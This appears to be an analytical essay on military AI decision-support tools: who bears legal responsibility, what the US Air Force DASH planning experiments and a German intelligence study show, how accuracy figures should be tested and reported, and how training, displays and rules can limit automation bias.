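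The time estimates also measure responsibility only indirectly. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, people who gave orders and people who only passed them on differed in how responsible they felt, but not in their time estimates. Orders seem to weaken the sense of agency even without a formal hierarchy. *Only giving orders?* found this effect when the orders came from another participant who had swapped roles with the person obeying. If software weakens felt responsibility, it would add to an effect that armies already have on their members.

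### Who must make the legal decision

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must make the legal determinations in an attack, such as whether a person is a lawful target or whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. It sets out this position in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, in comments on a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel. Individuals and their commanders remain responsible for these decisions and cannot transfer that responsibility to a computer program. The ICRC concedes that decision-support systems may make it harder to prove an individual's criminal guilt.

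The ICRC accepts that commanders must assess available information from all sources and that well-designed systems may help them do so, but it thinks relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the law. Users therefore need to understand the system's limits, compare its output with another source and have time to deliberate. The ICRC adds that slowing down, which soldiers call tactical patience, is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

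Critics of such caution point out that refusing a better tool can also kill people. *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that a state ought to use a technology that reduces risk to soldiers and is as effective as the alternatives. The argument concerns autonomous weapons that obey the laws of war as well as human-operated systems do on average, but it extends naturally to decision support and to risks to civilians. If a staff would hit the wrong building in 5 of every 100 strikes unaided and in 2 with software, refusing the software would mean hitting three more wrong buildings per 100 strikes. Since the law requires all feasible precautions, a commander who leaves a proven aid switched off may have to justify that choice.

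Fewer errors per strike would not spare more buildings if the staff carried out more than two and a half times as many strikes. An average can also hide whom the errors harm. The ICRC warns that a system may misjudge people who carry weapons legitimately, such as police officers, and they would be in greater danger even if the overall error rate fell.

The two views are compatible for most uses, because a person can make the legal decision with the help of a more accurate aid. They conflict when human involvement makes the results worse. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, the AI improved accuracy only when it left people a single option. Suppose software recommends 100 targets, of which 95 are genuine. A reviewer then cancels ten strikes, two on wrong targets and eight on genuine ones. The share of correct decisions falls from 95% to 89%, so by that measure the army would do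 better without the reviewer.

But the reviewer has also prevented two wrongful strikes, while causing eight targets to be missed. If a wrongful strike does nine times as much harm as a missed target, as in the gunner's example, the review is well worth having. It stops being worthwhile once a missed target does more than a quarter as much harm as a wrongful strike, as might happen when the target is a missile launcher about to fire on a town.

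## Performance tests, training and display design

Whether a reviewer improves on the software depends on how often each is wrong and which mistakes each makes. A soldier can't learn this by inspecting the software, so he needs tests done in conditions like his own. The most direct test is to give the same task to people with the software and people without it.

### The US Air Force's planning experiments

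Since April 2025 the US Air Force has run such comparisons in Las Vegas under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Programmers, mostly from private companies, have a week or two to build tools for air battle managers, the crews who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. Most of the published results come from Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for the 505th Command and Control Wing, so they are the Air Force's account of its own project.

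| Experiment | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Find the possible and permitted actions against an object | Crews with tools decided seven times as fast | Software errors "on par" with human errors |
| DASH 2, August 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Software: 10 plans in about 8 seconds. People: 3 in about 16 minutes | On par with people, though some plans would not have worked |
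| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build complete plans with supporting forces | Software: under a minute. People: about 19 minutes | Best tool: 97% of plans viable. People: 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six taskings in the time of one, according to one captain | No error rates published |

In DASH 1, crews worked through a combat scenario with their usual equipment and then a similar one with the new tools, according to Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025). Because the tools always came second, part of the improvement may have come from practice. Giving half the crews the tools first would have separated the effect of the tools from that of practice.

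*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that the software in DASH 2 was as accurate as people, and that one adjustment to an algorithm "would have raised" its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The higher figure is a forecast, and the adjusted version would need its own test. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), however, Major General Robert Claude said that some of the plans were not completely viable and described the errors as subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. An officer needs more expertise to catch an error like that than to reject an absurd plan.

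DASH 3 produced the most striking result, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) presents it as proof of AI's potential. The project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave several caveats in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a drifting warship. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of missile and jammer performance, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The developers of the best tool had also cleaned up the data and converted the written guidance into a form their software could process. None of the companies'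 tools was ready for operational use.

The 97% is slightly inflated because it is the score of the best of several tools. If seven tools were each right 90% of the time and each produced 30 plans, the best of the seven would score about 97% on average. This effect cannot explain a gap of 49 points, but the winning tool would probably do somewhat worse in another test. The Air Force itself judged which plans were viable, and neither article explains who the judges were, what standard they applied or whether they knew which plans came from software.

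Organisers simulated the weather by hand in DASH 3, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the result does not show that the tools had stopped making the kind of mistake Claude reported from DASH 2. It is good evidence that well-prepared software can beat tired, hurried people at unfamiliar planning problems with a lot of new data, but weaker evidence about experienced crews doing their usual work. DASH 2, where the task was probably more familiar, found no such gap.

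### Fast plans and sound plans

Officials and journalists have given very different figures for the speed of DASH 2. Breaking Defense calculated that the software was 400 times as fast, based on the average time per plan. It was 120 times as fast when measured by the wait for a complete set of options. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that the machines made recommendations "16-fold faster". All three figures may be correct measures of different things, but none includes the time an officer needs to check a plan.

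If each plan takes two minutes to check, an officer needs 20 minutes to check all ten of the software's plans, longer than the 16 minutes people took to write three of their own. If he stops at the first sound plan, and 70% of them are sound, he needs about three minutes on average. The software then saves a lot of time, if he can recognise a sound plan. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, too many for anyone to check.

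MASH, the "multi" version of DASH, connected separate tools so that one identified possible actions, the next matched weapons to them and the last built the plan. Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each tool is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the final plan is free of error only 73% of the time. In Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, a captain says that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, so his comparison also includes the effect of a week's practice. The operators were also the expert evaluators and gave the developers immediate feedback. This probably improved the tools, but people who helped to build them are not the best judges of whether they work. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still under way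 and that "initial trends" showed faster decisions.

Another sprint followed in July 2026, according to Henley's U.S. Air Force article *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The rules of engagement changed while the scenario was running. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the experiments now present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic but harder to score, as with the triage dilemmas, and the article gives no times or error rates.

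### Intelligence analysis in 30 minutes

A German experiment compared people with and without AI more carefully, though on a small scale. For *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (2025), Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues randomly split 29 soldiers into a group of 14 with AI functions and a group of 15 without. Both groups had the same 50 news articles mentioning Syria and poison gas, only about a third of which were directly useful. The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer questions about the 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun and 5 minutes to judge how likely various claims were. The AI functions answered questions in ordinary language with references, summarised articles, and marked names and places. The group without AI had a keyword search.

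Seven experienced analysts, whose answers set the standard, did the same task without AI or a time limit and took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. The soldiers with AI scored over six and a half points higher in total than those without, and their probability estimates were closer to the experts'. The clearest gains were on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people were injured. The experiment found no significant benefit on questions that required an argument or involved conflicting accounts.

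Two trick questions had no positive answer. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed, when none had. The AI search answered both wrongly because it always found a passage that seemed to fit. Other mistakes were easier to notice than a false answer with a reference attached. For example, three soldiers stopped using the function that marked names after it had labelled people as places.

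The experiment is better evidence that AI improves quick factual work than that it saves time. Nitzl and colleagues compare the experts' time with the soldiers' 30 minutes and suggest that AI can save time, but the soldiers without AI also had 30 minutes, so the comparison reflects only the time limit. Both groups did worse on the last questions as time ran out, so some of the gain from AI may have come from getting through more articles. The sample is small, and one of the four researchers works for the AI company Aleph Alpha.

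### What a test record should contain

Software can be accurate on average and still fail in the conditions a soldier faces. Suppose testers show the checkpoint software 1,000 figures and it labels 950 correctly.

| Conditions | Figures | Labelled correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Dusk | 80 | 52 | 65% |
| Dusk, object deliberately hidden | 20 | 7 | 35% |
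| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The manufacturer can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, but at dusk the gunner's software is wrong about a third of the time, and more often against people trying to fool it. The last row before the total contains so few cases that the true accuracy there could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%. Even the 65% figure combines two errors with very different consequences, missing a hostile figure and raising a false alarm. If a tenth of figures are hostile, software that never raises an alarm is right 90% of the time but misses every hostile figure.

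A useful record would therefore contain at least the following:

- **Missed threats and false alarms, counted separately** for each type of terrain, light, sensor and opponent, with the number of cases behind each rate.
- **Behaviour when the enemy interferes.** Testers should jam the data link, cover part of the camera's view and let a team that knows the software try to deceive it. They should record whether the software warns its user, stops or continues to produce confident labels.
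- **Results for people alone, software alone and both together.** DASH 3 published the first two. The third can be lower than either, if people reject good plans and accept bad ones.
- **The version tested**, with new results after every update.

To show that a false-alarm rate is below about 1.1%, testers need roughly 270 harmless figures without a false alarm. Three kinds of terrain, two levels of light and two sensors make 12 combinations, so testing each one to that standard takes about 3,240 figures. Testers can run a new version of the software on old footage overnight, but testing it together with its users takes up soldiers' time again.

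Skipping that second test can be fatal. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how Boeing added software to help keep its 737 Max airliner stable, without properly explaining the change to pilots. Two crashes killed 346 people. American investigators found that the pilots had not responded to the software's mistaken activation in the way Boeing had assumed when it assessed the danger.

Good results in one setting can also disappear in another. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that an experimental Air Force target-recognition system did well in perfect conditions but failed when its context changed. That system is older than the DASH tools, so its failure does not show what current software can do, but the case for testing each setting separately applies to newer software too.

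### Questions that a record cannot settle

Some tasks are too broad or unpredictable for any test record to cover. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, ask commanders to consider whether a system's purpose is well defined, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how its operator will understand the output. The title refers to King Croesus, who lost his own empire by attacking Persia after an oracle told him that the attack would destroy a great empire.

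They describe four limits on what a system can safely do:

1. **Changes of context.** A system trained to spot flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may fail in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Operators do not always notice the decline.
2. **Prediction.** Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land, because the missile obeys known physical laws. Forecasts of uprisings or attacks deserve more suspicion. Even weather forecasts, which have physics and plentiful measurements behind them, are reliable for only about a week.
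3. **Unclear scope.** Some companies have demonstrated a single assistant, built on a large language model, that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to drones. Testing it on one of these tasks does not justify using it for another, and its conversational manner encourages people to treat it as a companion.
4. **Uncertainty that no data can remove.** A person can toss a coin until he is sure that it is fair and still not know how the next toss will fall. An enemy's next move is similar.

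Newer models are more capable than those of 2024, which weakens the second and third warnings in practice, but because they can do more, there are also more tasks to test. The first limit applies to people as well. The crews in DASH 3 faced a change of context and coped worse than the best software. Probasco and colleagues also cite research showing that few tactical or operational models not based on physics have ever been adequately validated, although commanders have long used them. A commander should therefore ask for evidence about the older method too before rejecting its replacement.

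Even so, the fourth limit has a practical consequence for displays. If software ranks three routes that an enemy column might take, a sensible staff prepares for more than the first, because the first choice can be wrong most of the time even when the ranking is excellent.

### Training on known failures

Provision G of the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy calls on states to train the people who use military AI, and those who approve its use, to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" and to reduce automation bias. Training those who approve its use is valuable because a commander who misunderstands an accuracy figure can mislead a whole unit. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. But it is not a treaty, and the provision does not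 define "sufficiently" or require an examination.

The US Army's experience with Patriot shows that training can also make reliance worse. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite criticism that Patriot training consisted more of rote drills than of practice in judgement. Official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. They contrast Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis, where several qualified sailors take part in identifying a single aircraft and a 1991 training manual warned that equipment for identifying friendly aircraft could malfunction. Under the same manual, however, crews had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came, so they could not always act on what they knew about the fault.

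A more specific form of training shows crews the system's actual mistakes, such as the shadows it confuses with rifles, and then hides similar mistakes among correct labels during practice. The support for this is indirect. The review of automation bias that Kahn and colleagues cite found more errors when automation was constantly accurate, so crews that see only correct labels in training may learn not to check. The West Point cadets made fewer errors than civilians, but the two groups differed in too many ways to attribute this to the cadets' training. None of the target identification experiments randomly assigned some soldiers to training on a system's mistakes and others to no such training.

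This training takes hours or days beforehand but adds almost no time to the eight seconds at the barrier. Crews have to repeat it when an update changes the system's errors, and it cannot teach them to spot a trick that the enemy has not used yet. Instructors also need to show enough correct labels, because a course made up only of failures could teach a crew to reject every label.

### Displays of uncertainty

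A display can help a gunner more if it separates strong alarms from weak ones instead of showing the same word for both. In the invented checkpoint example, 900 of the software's 1,350 alarms were correct. Suppose the software could mark 600 of them as strong, with 570 correct, and the other 750 as weak, with 330 correct. The probability of hostility would then be 95% after a strong alarm and 44% after a weak one, even though the software is no more accurate overall.

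If a wrongful shot counts as nine times as bad as a missed threat, firing only on strong alarms produces 30 wrongful shots and 330 missed threats, a loss of 600 units. The loss is 900 if the gunner always holds fire and 585 if he waits for the comrade to confirm each alarm. The better display would thus provide nearly all the benefit of the comrade's second opinion without the wait. The gunner would still have a legal duty to verify the target as far as feasible, so he would need to look even after a strong alarm.

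Reading a colour or a single word probably takes less than a second, while reading a number and deciding what it means takes longer. The greater burden is on testers, who have to confirm that alarms marked "95%" are right about 95 times in 100, at dusk as well as in daylight. Software trained on daylight pictures may give a blurred shape an equally high score, and a score that stays high while accuracy collapses would be worse than none.

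Direct evidence from combat tasks is lacking. The cadets responded to a stated record of testing, and source data narrowed the gap between software and analysts in the Israeli experiment. Neither result shows that people became better at rejecting wrong advice. More information can also overwhelm people. When ice disrupted the speed readings of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 and the autopilot shut off, a flurry of warnings made it very hard for the pilots to recognise that the aircraft had stalled, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita. They recommend that designers keep displays consistent and explain any changes to existing users. For the gunner, this probably means a single, clear indication of doubt that always appears in the same place.

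### Deciding before seeing the advice

Forming an opinion before seeing the software's output keeps a person's judgement independent, but it takes time. A gunner who has eight seconds and uses three to form an opinion has five left for everything else. One way to avoid the delay is to add a second person, so that one watches the road without seeing the labels while the other watches the screen.

In a headquarters, the time required depends on how much the staff have to decide before they see the software's plans. If officers had to write complete plans first, they would spend the 16 or 19 minutes that the DASH tools were meant to save. A faster method is to list what any acceptable plan must include, such as enough fuel and a sensor that works in the forecast weather, and check the software's plans against the list. This takes a few minutes and would catch the type of mistake that Claude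 described, but it would not catch a missing requirement that the staff had also forgotten.

Research on combining separately formed judgements supports having people decide before they see the advice. The military experiments cannot show how much this helps, because every participant in the aircraft and drone studies gave a first answer, leaving no comparison group that saw the advice immediately. Participants in the drone study still changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. People who have committed to an answer may also defend it when it is wrong. Deciding first therefore seems most useful when a unit has a rule for handling disagreements.

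### Rules for following, checking and ignoring

The strictest rule of this kind is not to intervene. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) describes how pilots of the US Navy's F/A-18 fighter keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from a carrier. The computer sets the angle the aircraft needs, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots must stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely. Kahn argues that merely requiring a human in the loop gives a false sense of security.

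Catapult launches are a good case for such a rule because they happen in much the same way each time, engineers can test them and no enemy is disguising the runway. A checkpoint needs a rule with more parts. Based on the test record above, a commander might order the crew to:

- **follow** any alarm by taking cover and shouting a warning, since these actions do little harm if the alarm is false;
- **check** every alarm with the comrade on the roof before firing, unless an attack has visibly begun;
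- **ignore** the labels, including the absence of one, at dusk, when the camera is faulty or after an update that nobody has tested.

A crew that has practised the rule can recall it almost instantly, and the commander can work out the difficult trade-offs in advance. A check still takes as long as the comrade needs to answer. The rule must also specify who decides when dusk has begun, or the crew will argue about it when they need to act.

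There is good evidence that such rules affect behaviour, but some of it comes from bad rules, such as the Patriot's automatic default and the manual's instruction about silent aircraft. A bad rule leads an entire force to make the same mistake, so Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend that organisations review their policies regularly and update them as the technology changes. An enemy who learns a rule can also exploit it. If the rule is to ignore the labels at dusk, for instance, the enemy can attack then, so commanders should not rely on that rule alone.

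### How armies certify people

Tests and shared experience give soldiers reason to rely on a comrade without knowing how his brain works. Armies make recruits pass tests, require soldiers to requalify with their weapons, and send units through exercises in which observers look for mistakes. After months together, the members of a platoon also know who panics and who exaggerates. Kahn argues that armies' control over testing, doctrine and training gives them an advantage over civilian organisations in governing AI.

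Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that civilian drivers can receive new automated functions through a software update, with written notes but no test. They recommend qualification standards for users. A military version could require crews to pass a test on when to reject a label as well as how to operate the screen. This would take time away from other training, and crews would need to requalify after major updates.

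Software has to be tested in more conditions than a person does. A soldier who can recognise a rifle in daylight will usually recognise one beside an unfamiliar wall, but examiners cannot assume the same of software. Software is also easier to test at length, because it can label 3,240 figures without the lapses that boredom causes in people. The result applies to every copy of that version, but so does any flaw, whereas a sentry's poor eyesight endangers only one checkpoint. An update can change every copy overnight without changing the name on the screen.

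Human qualifications are also limited in scope. The crews in DASH 3 were trained military personnel, yet fewer than half of their plans for problems outside their specialities were viable. A marksmanship test shows that a soldier can hit a target, but not that he can tell a spade from a rifle at dusk. If a unit requires an error rate for the software but not for a comrade's judgement, it may reject the better adviser.

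Software most obviously lacks a reputation within the unit. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends appointing officers for responsible AI in military units, who would record system flaws and user mistakes much as the services already record accidents. If they also recorded errors that somebody caught in time, the unit would have the evidence that accident inquiries leave out.

At the checkpoint, the crew could log what the software and the comrade each reported before anyone knew what an approaching person was carrying. Searches would later settle some of the cases. The log would be biased, because the crew searches mainly people who look suspicious and never learns what those it turns away were carrying. To fill this gap, the unit could spend an hour each week on drills, with weapons unloaded, in which its own soldiers walk up at dusk with spades, cameras and rifles under blankets.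 These drills would test the comrade as well as the software.
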